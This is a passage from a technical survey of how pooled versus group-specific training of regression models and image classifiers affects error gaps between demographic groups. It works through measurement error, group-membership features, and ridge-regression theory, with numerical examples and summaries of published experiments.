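| Pooled, 50% in group 1 | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.837 | 0.245 | 0.82 |
| Pooled, 90% in group 1 | 0.565 | 0.509 | 1.076 | 0.567 | 1.89 |
| Pooled, 10% in group 1 | 0.787 | 0.665 | 0.801 | 0.136 | 0.45 |

The true relationship is the same in both groups, but the separate models' slopes differ because measurement error makes up a larger share of the variation in group 1's scores. The pooled model's slope lies between the two. When the groups are the same size, using the pooled slope adds 0.092 to group 1's prediction error and 0.037 to group 2's. The gap narrows only because predictions worsen more for group 1, the better-served group. When 90% of people are in group 1, the pooled slope is close to that group's own, so it adds only 0.009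 to group 1's prediction error but 0.276 to group 2's.

For one feature and equal means, the amplification ratio is V₁V₂/V², where V₁ and V₂ are the groups' variances in the observed feature, error included, and V is the variance in the pooled data. Here V₁ is 2 and V₂ is 5, so with groups of equal size V is 3.5 and the ratio is 10/3.5², or about 0.82. The product of two unequal positive numbers is less than the square of their average, so pooling equally large groups with different variances always shrinks the gap in this model. A difference in means only increases V, so it doesn't change this conclusion. Amplification requires the group with less spread to be a large enough majority, in this example more than about 61% of the population.

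Whether the model amplifies bias depends on the baseline as well as on the mix of groups. With groups of equal size, pooling reduces the gap by 18% relative to separate models. In the same case, the whole gap of 0.245 is excess relative to perfectly measured features, but there is no amplification relative to the labels, because average predictions match average labels in each group.

One way to close the gap is to replace the attenuated slope with the true slope of 1. The model then predicts everyone's observed score, and both groups have a squared error of 1. When 90% of people are in group 1, this slightly reduces group 2's error but nearly doubles group 1's. The flattened slope is biased as an estimate of how z affects y, but it has the lowest average error of any line for predicting y from a noisy x. Ting's remedy for neural networks estimates each example's true input along with the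 network's weights, and requires knowing the size of the errors in inputs and outputs.

Better measurement avoids this conflict. If the school averages two independent scores for each student, the error variance falls from 1 to 0.5. With equal group sizes, both groups' errors fall and the pooled gap drops from 0.245 to 0.083. Khani and Liang also suggest using repeated measurements to estimate the noise and correct for it.

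### Giving the model group membership

A student's group would not help predict the exam result if the model had the true value of z. Because the model has only a noisy measurement of z, group membership is evidence about the true value when the groups' averages differ. Least squares therefore gives membership weight, for the same reason that the employer in Phelps's analysis considers an applicant's group.

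Khani and Liang's Proposition 2 adds membership as a feature coded 0 or 1, which gives each group its own constant but leaves them a common slope. Let Λ′ be the same as Λ, except that it uses the average variance within groups in place of the variance of the whole population. Then

weight on membership = (Λ′β)ᵀΔμ

gap in average error = 0

gap in squared error = |(Λ′β)ᵀΔΣ(Λ′β)|.

The gap in average error disappears, and group sizes no longer have a separate term in the squared-error gap. But two people with identical true features now get different predictions if they belong to different groups, and the difference is exactly the model's weight on group membership. Khani and Liang call the resulting difference in losses the counterfactual loss discrepancy. It can be zero even when the groups' average losses differ. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on one type of person and 2 on another, whatever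 their group. If the first type makes up a quarter of one group and three quarters of the other, the average losses are 1.75 and 1.25.

Khani and Liang conclude that using membership reduces the gap between groups, which is always true of average error but not of squared error. Suppose, in the earlier example with equal group sizes, that group 2's mean is 3 points higher than group 1's. Without membership, the model underestimates group 2 by 0.26 points on average and overestimates group 1 by the same amount. The squared errors are 0.781 in group 1 and 0.871 in group 2. With membership, the average errors are zero and the squared errors fall to 0.592 and 0.837. Both groups benefit, but the gap in squared error grows from 0.09 to 0.245, and people with the same true feature now get predictions 0.86 points apart. The gap in squared error grows because, without membership, the difference in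 means adds to the population's variance and keeps the slope steep. Once membership accounts for that difference, the slope flattens, which is worse for the more widely spread group.

If the means are equal, group membership gets no weight as a separate feature, so the model must also be able to fit a different slope for each group. In this one-feature example, that is the same as training separate models. With separate slopes, a person whose true feature is 2 points above the mean gets a prediction that averages 1 point above the mean in group 1 and 1.6 points above it in group 2.

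Aigner and Cain described the same conflict in pay. If discrimination before entering the labor market has lowered one group's average skill, employers who use noisy tests will pay its members less than equally skilled workers from the other group, at every skill level. Aigner and Cain called this "profoundly disturbing," though they didn't classify it as economic discrimination by the employer, because average pay still matches average productivity. Phelps wrote that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

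Critics also object to comparing like individuals. Khani and Liang acknowledge the objection that it makes little sense to imagine someone with a different race or sex and everything else unchanged, partly because race and sex influence the features that the comparison holds fixed. An auditor also cannot directly check which people are alike, because nobody observes z.

There are also practical arguments for using group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that forbidding a model to use protected characteristics can harm the groups the rule is meant to protect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports that models given subgroup membership were calibrated for each subgroup.

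*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) gives a medical example, using logistic regression to predict colorectal cancer within ten years for 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants had more cancer than white participants but were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), which suggests that the family-history feature was less reliable for them. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by about 80% for white participants and 2% for Black participants. A model without race estimated a single increase of 26% for everyone.

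Adding race, both on its own and in combination with family history, stopped the model from underestimating Black participants' risk and overestimating white participants' risk. Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model's ability to rank people by risk hardly improved, rising from 0.606 to 0.613 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Poor records probably explain only a small part of the change in the high-risk group. Among people with no known family history, who made up 94% of Black participants, Black people had 38% higher odds of cancer than white people. Zink and colleagues attribute this difference to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care.

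### Student grades, law school and community crime

Khani and Liang tested their regression results by adding noise to real data. They rescaled every feature and target to a variance of 1 and fitted least squares with and without group membership, averaging over 100 random splits into training and test data. In one experiment they added equal amounts of random noise to all the features except membership. In another they effectively deleted features one at a time by adding noise with a variance of 10,000.

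The table shows how much the groups differ in the target. The last two columns, calculated from these differences and the group sizes, give the gap in squared error that would remain if noise destroyed all the features. The model would then predict the overall average for everyone or, if it were given group membership, each group's own average.

| Dataset and target | Groups | Larger group | Difference in means | Difference in variances | Limiting gap without membership | Limiting gap with membership |
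|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 US communities, violent crime rate | Racial makeup | 50% | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 20,798 law students, final grade average | Race | 86% | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| The same law students | Sex | 56% | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 649 Portuguese secondary students, final grade | Sex | 59% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The experiments with equal noise agree with the calculations. In the crime data, the squared-error gap grew as noise increased. Among law students, the gap between races grew only when the model was not given group membership, and the minority had the larger errors. The race groups have almost the same variance in final grades, so this gap comes from the size term in Proposition 1. White students make up 86% of the data, so the population average is close to theirs. Khani and Liang saw no increase in the squared-error gap between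 the sexes in either student dataset.

In the law school data, noise did not affect the gap only when students were compared by sex, though their introduction says this of the data as a whole. Male and female law students have nearly identical average grades and similar features, so flattening the weights affects both groups about equally. In all the other comparisons, including secondary students by sex, a model that was not given group membership increasingly overestimated one group and underestimated the other as noise grew.

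The original features already contained errors, and the true relationships were not exactly linear and may have differed between groups. The experiments therefore support the predictions about which datasets are sensitive to added noise, but they don't show how much of the gap in the original data came from measurement error.

### When the groups change

Using membership has a further drawback if the groups become more alike after training. Suppose group 1 catches up in the example where group 2's mean is 3 points higher. A model without membership immediately has no gap in average error, because its predictions depend only on people's scores. A model with membership still predicts 0.86 points more for members of group 2 than for members of group 1 with the same score, even though the groups' means are now equal.

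Retraining removes this difference only gradually if the old data stay in the training set. For groups with equal covariances, the gap in average error on the new population is roughly proportional to t, the fraction of training examples that predate the change (Proposition 3). With one old batch and K new batches of the same size, t is 1/(K + 1), so about a tenth of the original gap remains after nine new batches.

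Khani and Liang simulated such a change by reweighting the real datasets in which noise had produced large gaps, so that the groups had equal average features and outcomes. They trained models on 1,000 examples from the original data and increasing numbers from the reweighted data. The gap in average error was zero from the start for models that were not given group membership, and it shrank at about the predicted rate for models that were. These results cover only average error, and equal means do not remove the gap in squared error if one group's features still vary more than the other's.

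## Balanced image datasets: training groups together and apart

In the one-feature regression example, pooling two groups of equal size always shrank the gap between them. This does not always happen with image classifiers. When Bell and Sagun trained networks on balanced groups together and separately, pooling widened the gap for one network and narrowed it for another. Their results date from 2022 and 2023 and come from networks that are small by current standards.

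*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) had already compared the two ways of training and proposed separate classifiers as a remedy for bias toward a majority. One experiment trained linear support vector machines to detect whether a photograph showed a suit. Pooled and separate training were both 94.5% accurate, and the evidence that separate training reduced bias was anecdotal. Bell and Sagun used separate models as a baseline instead of a remedy.

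### Thirty tasks from CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Bell and Sagun sampled 30 classification tasks from it, each with two groups of images. The groups were the same size and had matched labels, so knowing an image's group did not help a network predict its label. For each task, they repeatedly trained networks on each group alone and on both together. Their amplification factor is the slope of a regression across the 30 tasks that predicts the accuracy gap between groups when they are trained together from the gap when they are trained separately.

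The factor was about 1.19 for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network design from 2015, and about 0.84 for LeNet, a much smaller design from the 1990s. When the separate-model gap was 10 points larger, the pooled gap was typically about 12 points larger with ResNet-18 and 8 points larger with LeNet. Bell and Sagun also estimated factors for different network widths, training lengths, penalties on large weights and penalties on gradients. They concluded that the disparity depends on the model, and that pooling amplifies it in the kinds of models people usually choose for high average accuracy.

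Measurement error may have lowered both factors. The separate-model gap is an estimate, and random error in it flattens the regression line, as in Khani and Liang's setting. If the error's variance were a fifth of the variance in the true gaps, a true factor of 1 would appear as 0.83, close to LeNet's figure. Repeated training reduces this error but can't eliminate it, because the number of test images is limited. Using the same test images for both gaps could instead raise the factors, because an unusually hard set of images for one group would enlarge both gaps.

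### Why the easier group might benefit

Bell and Sagun attribute amplification to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple solutions first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* had shown that networks can depend entirely on the simplest useful feature and ignore more complex ones that also predict the label. Bell and Sagun extend this idea from features to groups, and argue that training on a mixture favors whichever group is simpler for the model at the expense of the other. A later theoretical paper, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), also found an early preference for easy patterns, but it concerns spurious features, which Bell and Sagun's matched labels were meant to exclude.

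Least squares gives a simple example of one pattern delaying another. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1, and gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. The error in each weight shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's variance. When 1% of the error remains in the first weight, 32% remains in the second. If group 1's labels depend mainly on the first feature and group 2's on the second, stopping at that point leaves group 2 with much larger errors, even though one model could eventually fit both groups perfectly.

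Even without a preference for simplicity, a fully trained pooled model can treat groups unequally if the groups need different weights. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a version of this problem called feature conflict, in which the features that minimize error for the majority differ from those the minority needs. It argues that separate classifiers for easy and hard subgroups can then reduce the error of the worst-served group.

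LeNet's factor is harder to interpret. Its small size may prevent it from favoring the simpler group, or it may just perform poorly on both groups when it has to learn their images together. Suppose separate models are 90% and 80% accurate on a two-class task, and a pooled model is 72% and 66% accurate. The gap falls from 10 points to 6, but both groups are worse off. The gap shrinks to zero as both accuracies approach chance, so a factor below 1 is an improvement only if the groups' accuracies don't drop.

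The accuracy gap between groups with separately trained models also has more than one possible cause. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes a chest X-ray model that was less accurate for women than for men on some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), even when it was trained only on women. The diseases might be harder to see in women, but the review also cites experimental evidence that such differences are due to the particular datasets.

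In CIFAR-100 too, one group's pictures may be more varied, its classes may look more alike, or its labels may contain more mistakes. Bell and Sagun measured neither feature covariance nor label noise, so their experiments show that pooling the groups changes the gap, but not which difference between them is responsible. Subramonian and colleagues later set each difference exactly in their theory of ridge regression.

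### A linear layer on photographs of homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, with a record of each household's income. Bell and Sagun divided the images into four groups by income quartile. They took fixed features from a network already trained on other images and trained only a single linear layer to recognize the objects. The layer scores each kind of object by a weighted sum of the features and chooses the one with the highest score. This model is the closest in their experiments to the linear classifiers that lenders use.

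Bell and Sagun again compared one model for everyone with a separate model for each income quartile. Pooling produced larger differences in accuracy between quartiles than separate training did. They show these differences in a bar chart without giving their sizes, so one cannot compare the result with the factor of 1.19.

The pooled and separate layers receive the same fixed features, so the change in the gap has to come from the training of the linear layer. If the original network learned mostly from pictures of wealthier homes, its features may be less informative about poorer ones, but this weakness affects both kinds of layer. Unlike a full network, which might fail to develop features for a group, a pooled layer can only give the existing features weights that suit some groups better than others.

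The Dollar Street groups, unlike those in the CIFAR-100 tasks, did not have matched labels, and a difference in label frequencies can amplify bias on its own. In an extreme case, two groups are equally large and the features are useless. Group 1's pictures are 80% stoves and 20% beds, while group 2's are 30% stoves and 70% beds. Separate models predict the more common object in each group and are right 80% and 70% of the time. The pooled model predicts "stove" for every picture, because stoves are 55% of the total, and is right 80% and 30% of the time. The gap grows from 10 points to 50, even though neither group's pictures are harder to recognize. Informative features would weaken this effect, but it could explain part of the Dollar Street result.

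Another possible cause is the amount of training data. The pooled layer learns from four times as many pictures as each quartile's own layer. This should reduce random error for every group, but it may help some more than others. Homes in the middle quartiles resemble those in the quartiles above and below, while the poorest homes resemble only those in the quartile above. If pooling raised accuracy from 50% to 54% in the poorest quartile and from 60% to 68% in the richest, the gap would widen by 4 points even though both groups benefited. A lender or a school would judge that differently from a loss of accuracy in the poorest group.

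The number of features also matters, but the paper is inconsistent about it. It names ResNet-18 as the source of the features in the main text and ResNet-50 in an appendix. The standard versions of these networks produce 512 and 2,048 features, so the feature-to-sample ratio, φ, could differ by a factor of four. The extra random error from a high φ would affect the quartile models more than the pooled one.

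Bell and Sagun's other real-world test used FairFace, a set of face photographs designed to be balanced by race. Compared with separate training, pooling the groups widened the gap for images annotated as Black and narrowed it for images annotated as white. With more than two groups, averaging such opposite changes into a single amplification factor might suggest that pooling has little effect, even if one group is clearly worse off.

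### No amplification when labels and groups are unrelated

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found no amplification in data where group and label were unrelated, which appears to contradict Bell and Sagun. They created two groups by inverting some images and leaving others unchanged. To vary the link between group and label, they inverted a share ½ − ε of the images with positive labels and ½ + ε of those with negative labels. At ε = 0, inversion carries no information about the label. At ε = 0.3, 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones are inverted. They measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric.

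Hall and colleagues found no amplification at ε = 0 but found it consistently at intermediate values, both with ResNet-18 on pictures of clothing and with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with Bell and Sagun's results because the two studies measure different things. The rates of positive predictions can match the labels in both groups even when the gap in errors is larger or smaller than with separate models. Hall and colleagues' groups were also about equally difficult, since inversion hardly changes the content of a picture, whereas Bell and Sagun removed the link between group and label and kept the difference in difficulty.

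Both studies nevertheless suggest that models learn easy patterns first. With ε = 0.3, Hall and colleagues' networks amplified bias most strongly early in training, because inversion is easier to detect than an image's content. When the roles were swapped, with inversion as the label and content determining the group, the networks instead reduced the bias early in training. Hall and colleagues also blended a picture indicating the group with one indicating the class. The networks amplified bias mainly when the group picture was more visible.

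Amplification was lowest at intermediate network depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and rose on either side. A weight decay of 0.00052 minimized amplification, while 0.00019 gave the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone would not have minimized bias. Very small training sets produced little amplification, probably because the networks failed to learn the link between group and label. Beyond a certain training set size, adding more data reduced amplification. These results apply to the label-based measure and don't show whether a larger network or a longer training run would widen the gap relative to separate models.

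### Changing the mix of training data

If pooling hurts one group, one response is to give that group more weight, either by collecting more of its data or by oversampling, which means repeating its examples during training. In the school example from the beginning, the single line had squared errors of 21 in group 1 and 25 in group 2. Counting each pupil in group 2 about 2.4 times moves the slope from 0.60 to 0.69 and makes both errors about 23.5. Group 2's error falls by 1.5 but group 1's rises by 2.5, so the average error rises. Counting group 2's pupils four times reverses the gap, with errors of about 26 in group 1 and 23 in group 2. The school already has plenty of data, so recruiting more pupils from group 2 would have the same effect as repeating the existing ones. If data were scarce, new examples would also reduce random error, but repeating old ones would not.

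This remedy works only when model weights that suit one group do not suit another. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how often this happens. They trained networks on a random sample, then retrained the last layer on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The data included chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. Some groups' accuracy did not depend on their share. For example, the chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether the retraining data contained none of them or only them. But the skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none from that source. Groups with poor initial accuracy often gained nothing from a larger share.

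Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how far apart the groups are in the network's features. They measure this by total variation distance, which compares images with the same label and takes the largest difference between two groups' probabilities of having features in any one region. If the distance is at most ε (unrelated to Hall and colleagues' ε), changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The pooled gap is also limited. If the groups have matched labels, the accuracy gap of any single classifier using those features is at most ε, because the classifier is right on images with a given label exactly when their features fall in a particular region.

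They also applied the test to two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by procedure type or X-ray angle raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. In such models, pooled and separate layers would probably give similar accuracies for demographic groups, but the amplification ratio could still be large if the gap between separate models is small.

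Alloula and colleagues' experiment is the closest recent counterpart to Bell and Sagun's. The important difference is that a group in Alloula and colleagues' experiment has twice as many of its own examples at a 100% share as in a balanced mixture, whereas Bell and Sagun's pooled model keeps all of each group's examples and adds the other group's. No one appears to have published a repeat of Bell and Sagun's full comparison on models from 2025 or 2026.

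Research on groups of unequal size still compares shared models with separate ones. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), ordinary pooled training did worse than separate training in every setting. In the main experiment, the rarest group's loss was 0.51 above its best achievable loss, compared with 0.02 for the largest group. Training on each group's excess over its own best loss, rather than on raw loss, brought a shared model's performance close to that of the separate models, even when the groups had no input measurements in common.

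Current image models still perform worse for lower-income groups, but tests of them usually don't include models trained separately on each group, which are needed to show whether pooling contributes to the gap. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image model with 7 billion parameters, reports performance 23% lower for the lowest income group than for the highest. In tests on Dollar Street, *STAMP* (2026) found that better models were more accurate at all income levels, but that the gains were larger for higher-income households.

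*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some gaps between groups come from the decision threshold. The study used logistic regression on fixed features from nine public image models to detect 13 findings in chest X-rays. Within each of two hospitals, none of the 117 classifiers differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked images with a finding above images without one. But when all groups shared a threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at the first hospital and 54 at the second. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. The tests could have missed moderate differences in ranking, because a difference at the first hospital typically had to exceed 0.08 to be significant, on a scale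 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate thresholds for each group could reduce the false-positive gaps without retraining. Bell and Sagun compared accuracy, which depends on both ranking and threshold, so part of the amplification they found could also come from a shared decision rule that suits one group better.

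## Ridge regression on two groups with different feature covariances

Subramonian and colleagues' theory of ridge regression let them vary one difference between the groups at a time, which Bell and Sagun's image experiments did not allow. When there are many features and training examples, the theory gives each group's average error under a pooled model and under separate models. Because this is regression, the errors are squared errors in a predicted number, not wrong decisions.

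### The data model

A person belongs to group 1 with probability p₁ and to group 2 with probability p₂. Within group s, the features x follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σₛ. The true outcome is the linear score x·w*ₛ, and the recorded outcome is this score plus normal noise with variance σₛ². Group membership is not one of the model's inputs.

The true weights are random too. With d features, w*₁ has covariance Θ/d and the difference w*₂ − w*₁ has covariance Δ/d. Θ sets how strongly the features affect the outcome, and Δ sets how much the true weights differ between the groups. If Δ is zero, both groups have the same true weights. Otherwise group 2's weights tend to be larger in magnitude, because they equal group 1's weights plus an independent difference.

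Because both groups' features average zero, the effects that Khani and Liang traced to differences in group means cannot arise here. The features also contain no measurement error. The remaining factors are feature spread, label noise, the difference in true weights and the amount of data.

The formulas become exact as the number of features d and the number of examples n grow with their ratio φ = d/n fixed. They also require the two covariance matrices to share the same axes, meaning that the same combinations of features are uncorrelated in both groups, although each combination can vary by a different amount in each group. The theory can then treat each axis separately. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, needed the same condition for a related result about ridge regression on mixed data. They conjecture that it is only a technical requirement,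 and their simulations matched the theory even in settings well outside its assumptions.

### Unlimited data

With unlimited data and a negligible penalty, label noise averages out. The pooled model then minimizes

p₁(w − w*₁)ᵀΣ₁(w − w*₁) + p₂(w − w*₂)ᵀΣ₂(w − w*₂).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p₁Σ₁(w − w*₁) + p₂Σ₂(w − w*₂) = 0, so the pooled weights are

w = (p₁Σ₁ + p₂Σ₂)⁻¹(p₁Σ₁w*₁ + p₂Σ₂w*₂).

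This is an average of the two groups' true weights in which each group counts in proportion to its size and feature covariance. The school's common slope of 0.6 was an example with a single feature.

Suppose the groups are equally large and the features are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. If the groups' true weights differ by a vector of length δ, the pooled weights lie on the line between them, δ/3 from group 1's and 2δ/3 from group 2's. The prediction errors are 2 × (δ/3)² = 2δ²/9 for group 1 and 1 × (2δ/3)² = 4δ²/9 for group 2, while separate models would have no error.

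Group 2's prediction error is twice group 1's. Its lower variance halves the prediction error caused by any given error in the weights, but its weight error is twice as large, which quadruples the prediction error because the weight error is squared. In general, for equally large groups with proportional covariances, the prediction errors are inversely proportional to the variances. The two groups' prediction errors would be equal, at 0.34δ² each, if group 2 made up about 59% of the data.

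Two groups with different feature covariances can still have the same overall error. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances of 2 and 1 in group 1 and 1 and 2 in group 2, and the groups' true weights differ by δ on each feature. Each group then has an error of 2δ²/9 from the feature that varies more in its own data and 4δ²/9 from the other, for a total of 2δ²/3.

Differences in how features correlate can produce a gap in error between groups even when every feature has the same variance in both. Take two features with a variance of 1, uncorrelated in group 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 in group 2. The correct weight on feature A is 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, and the correct weight on feature B is 0 in both. The pooled model gives A a weight of 0.40 and B a weight of 0.24. The resulting errors are 0.22 in group 1 and 0.18 in group 2.

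With unlimited data and a negligible penalty, if both groups have the same true weights, the pooled model recovers those weights whatever the covariances, and both groups have zero error. In this setting, different covariances cause a gap in error only if the groups' true weights also differ.

### Limited data and the same true weights

This changes when data are limited. Suppose each group has 500 people and there are 100 uncorrelated features, so φ is 0.1. Each feature again has a variance of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. Both groups have the same true weights and a label noise variance of 1, and there is no penalty.

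A separate model has 100 features and 500 examples, a feature-to-sample ratio of 0.2. Least squares then has an average error of 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25 times the noise variance. The exact factor is 100/399, or about 0.251, so the formula for very large datasets is accurate at this size. The error does not depend on the feature variance. Doubling that variance makes the examples more informative, which halves the squared error in the weights, but it also doubles the effect of that error on predictions.

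The table shows what happens when a model trained on one group, or on both, makes predictions for each group.

| Trained on | Squared error in the weights | Prediction error, group 1 | Prediction error, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Group 2 only | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Both groups | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

Group 2 would do better with group 1's model than with its own. Under the pooled model, group 2 benefits from group 1's more informative examples, and its predictions are less sensitive than group 1's to errors in the weights. Pooling therefore creates an error gap of 0.075 between the groups, where separate models have none, but it also reduces group 1's error by 40% and group 2's by 70%.

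The figures for the pooled model come from what mathematicians call fixed-point equations, in which each unknown depends on the others. Let e₁ and e₂ be discounts on the two groups' data, and let K be the resulting total variance per feature:

K = ½ × 2 × e₁ + ½ × 1 × e₂

e₁ = 1/(1 + 0.1 × 2/K)

e₂ = 1/(1 + 0.1 × 1/K).

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives K² − 1.2K − 0.18 = 0, so K is 1.335, e₁ is 0.870 and e₂ is 0.930.

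With unlimited data, φ would be zero, both discounts would be 1 and K would be the average variance, 1.5. With limited data K is smaller, because a model fits its own training examples too closely. The model's error on a training example from group s is eₛ times what it would be if training had omitted that example. Group 1's examples have larger features and pull the fit toward themselves more strongly, so e₁ is smaller than e₂. Wu and colleagues interpret the same quantities as effective sample sizes, with group 1's 500 examples counting as 435 and group 2's as 465.

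Each fitted weight has an average squared error of 1/(nK), as it would in ordinary regression on n examples with variance K. Adding up these errors over the d weights gives φ/K = 0.1/1.335 = 0.075, and multiplying by each group's feature variance gives the prediction errors of 0.150 and 0.075.

This gap would disappear if the model only had to predict whether the true score is above zero. When the features are uncorrelated and equally variable within each group, the chance of predicting the wrong sign depends on the angle between the fitted and true weights, not on the size of the features. Both groups share the same fitted and true weights, so the model would predict the wrong sign equally often for each, even though one group has twice the squared error.

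### The general formulas

For other covariances, penalties and noise levels, the two discounts are still the starting point. Write avg[A] for the average of the diagonal entries of a matrix A, and I for the identity matrix. The discounts solve

K = p₁e₁Σ₁ + p₂e₂Σ₂ + λI

eₖ = 1/(1 + φ avg[ΣₖK⁻¹]), for k = 1 and 2.

K is now a matrix. It takes the place of the covariance of the actual training sample plus the penalty. Predicting the average error also requires two quantities, u₁ and u₂, which depend on the group s that the model is tested on:

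Mₛ = Σₛ + p₁u₁Σ₁ + p₂u₂Σ₂

uₖ = φ eₖ² avg[ΣₖMₛK⁻²], for k = 1 and 2.

These equations are linear in u₁ and u₂, so they are easy to solve once e₁ and e₂ are known. Subramonian and colleagues prove that the pooled model's error on group s approaches Bₛ + Vₛ. With terms rearranged, the part due to label noise is

Vₛ = p₁σ₁²u₁ + p₂σ₂²u₂.

Each uₖ therefore measures how strongly noise in group k's labels affects predictions for group s. In the example with 1,000 people, u₁ = 0.191 and u₂ = 0.109 for group 1's predictions, and half of u₁ plus half of u₂ is 0.150. All of these values are half as large for group 2's predictions. The same formula applies when the groups have unequal noise.

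The other part, Bₛ, would remain if the labels had no noise. It depends on how much of the other group's weights the pooled model adopts. Let

A₁ = p₂e₂Σ₂K⁻¹ and A₂ = (p₁e₁Σ₁ + λI)K⁻¹.

Then

B₁ = avg[Δ(M₁A₁² + p₂u₂Σ₂(I − 2A₁))] + λ² avg[ΘM₁K⁻²]

B₂ = avg[Δ(M₂A₂² + p₁u₁Σ₁(I − 2A₂))] + λ² avg[ΘM₂K⁻²].

The terms with Δ come from the difference between the groups' true weights. With unlimited data and no penalty, u₁ and u₂ are zero and these terms reduce to the errors of 2δ²/9 and 4δ²/9 in the earlier example. The terms with Θ come from the penalty, which shrinks the weights toward zero. λ also appears in A₂ but not in A₁ because shrinkage also affects the difference between the groups' weights, which is part of group 2's weights. One formula in the paper's appendix omits a Δ that its proof includes.

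With limited data, a difference in true weights acts partly like label noise. The pooled model cannot fit both groups' outcomes, so the misfit varies from person to person, and the learned weights depend on which people are in the sample. This is why u₁ and u₂ appear in B₁ and B₂ even though these parts of the error do not come from label noise.

A separate model has only a fraction pₛ of the examples, so its feature-to-sample ratio is φₛ = φ/pₛ. Its theorem needs one unknown, κₛ, instead of four:

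κₛ − λ = φₛκₛ avg[Σₛ(Σₛ + κₛI)⁻¹].

κₛ is the effective penalty. It exceeds λ because having few examples restricts a model in much the same way as a penalty does. If Dₛ = avg[Σₛ²(Σₛ + κₛI)⁻²], the error approaches

(σₛ²φₛDₛ + κₛ² avg[ΘₛΣₛ(Σₛ + κₛI)⁻²]) / (1 − φₛDₛ),

where Θ₁ = Θ and Θ₂ = Θ + Δ. Dₛ is roughly the share of the features that the model really uses. It is 1 if there is no penalty and the group has more examples than features. The separate model's error is then σₛ²φₛ/(1 − φₛ) for any covariance matrix, not only for the simple ones in the example.

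Subramonian and colleagues also analyze models that first pass the features through a random projection, which represents the effect of model size. The error again splits into Bₛ and Vₛ, and each noise term still comes from one group. The equations take the parameter-to-sample ratio ψ as an additional input and have six unknowns instead of four.

### Where the equations come from

The weights in ridge regression depend on the inverse of a large random matrix, the covariance of the training sample plus the penalty. The error formula multiplies this inverse by other matrices, some of which are also random. The order of multiplication generally matters for matrices, so the ordinary rules for averaging independent numbers do not apply.

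Free probability supplies rules for large matrices instead. If two large random matrices are unrelated in a specific sense, called freeness, one can calculate the distribution of the eigenvalues of their sum or product from their separate eigenvalue distributions alone. With two groups, the error formula contains several random matrices inside and outside an inverse. In the operator-valued form of the theory, one arranges these matrices as blocks of a larger matrix so that no products remain, then solves for all the blocks together. This reduces an average over every possible training sample to the short list of equations above. Subramonian and colleagues released auto-fpt, a program that automates these calculations.

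The formulas still give an average, so a single model trained on a small sample can have a larger or smaller gap than they predict. The paper compares the theory with simulated and partly simulated data. In one simulation, with groups of equal size and a feature variance of 0.5 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, pooled models amplify bias in some conditions.

### How the gap depends on the feature-to-sample ratio

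The two worked examples isolate different causes. In a real dataset, both usually operate together, and they can favor opposite groups. The table gives the errors when both are present, calculated from the formulas above with feature variances of 2 and 1, equal group sizes, a noise variance of 1, no penalty, and true weights that differ by a vector of length 1.

| φ | Separate models, each group | Pooled, group 1 | Pooled, group 2 | Pooled gap |
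|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 4.00 | 1.56 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

When data are plentiful, the pooled weights are closer to group 1's, and group 2 has the larger error. When data are scarce, random error in the weights matters more, and it adds twice as much to group 1's error as to group 2's. The two effects cancel near φ = 0.15, where both groups have an error of about 0.57. At larger φ, group 1 has the larger error.

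The benefit of pooling also depends on φ. At φ = 0.1, separate models are better for both groups, because 500 examples from a group itself help it more than 1,000 from a mixture of both. At 0.2, pooling helps group 2 slightly and hurts group 1 slightly. At 0.3 and 0.4, it helps both groups a great deal, but the gap between the groups is larger than at 0.1.

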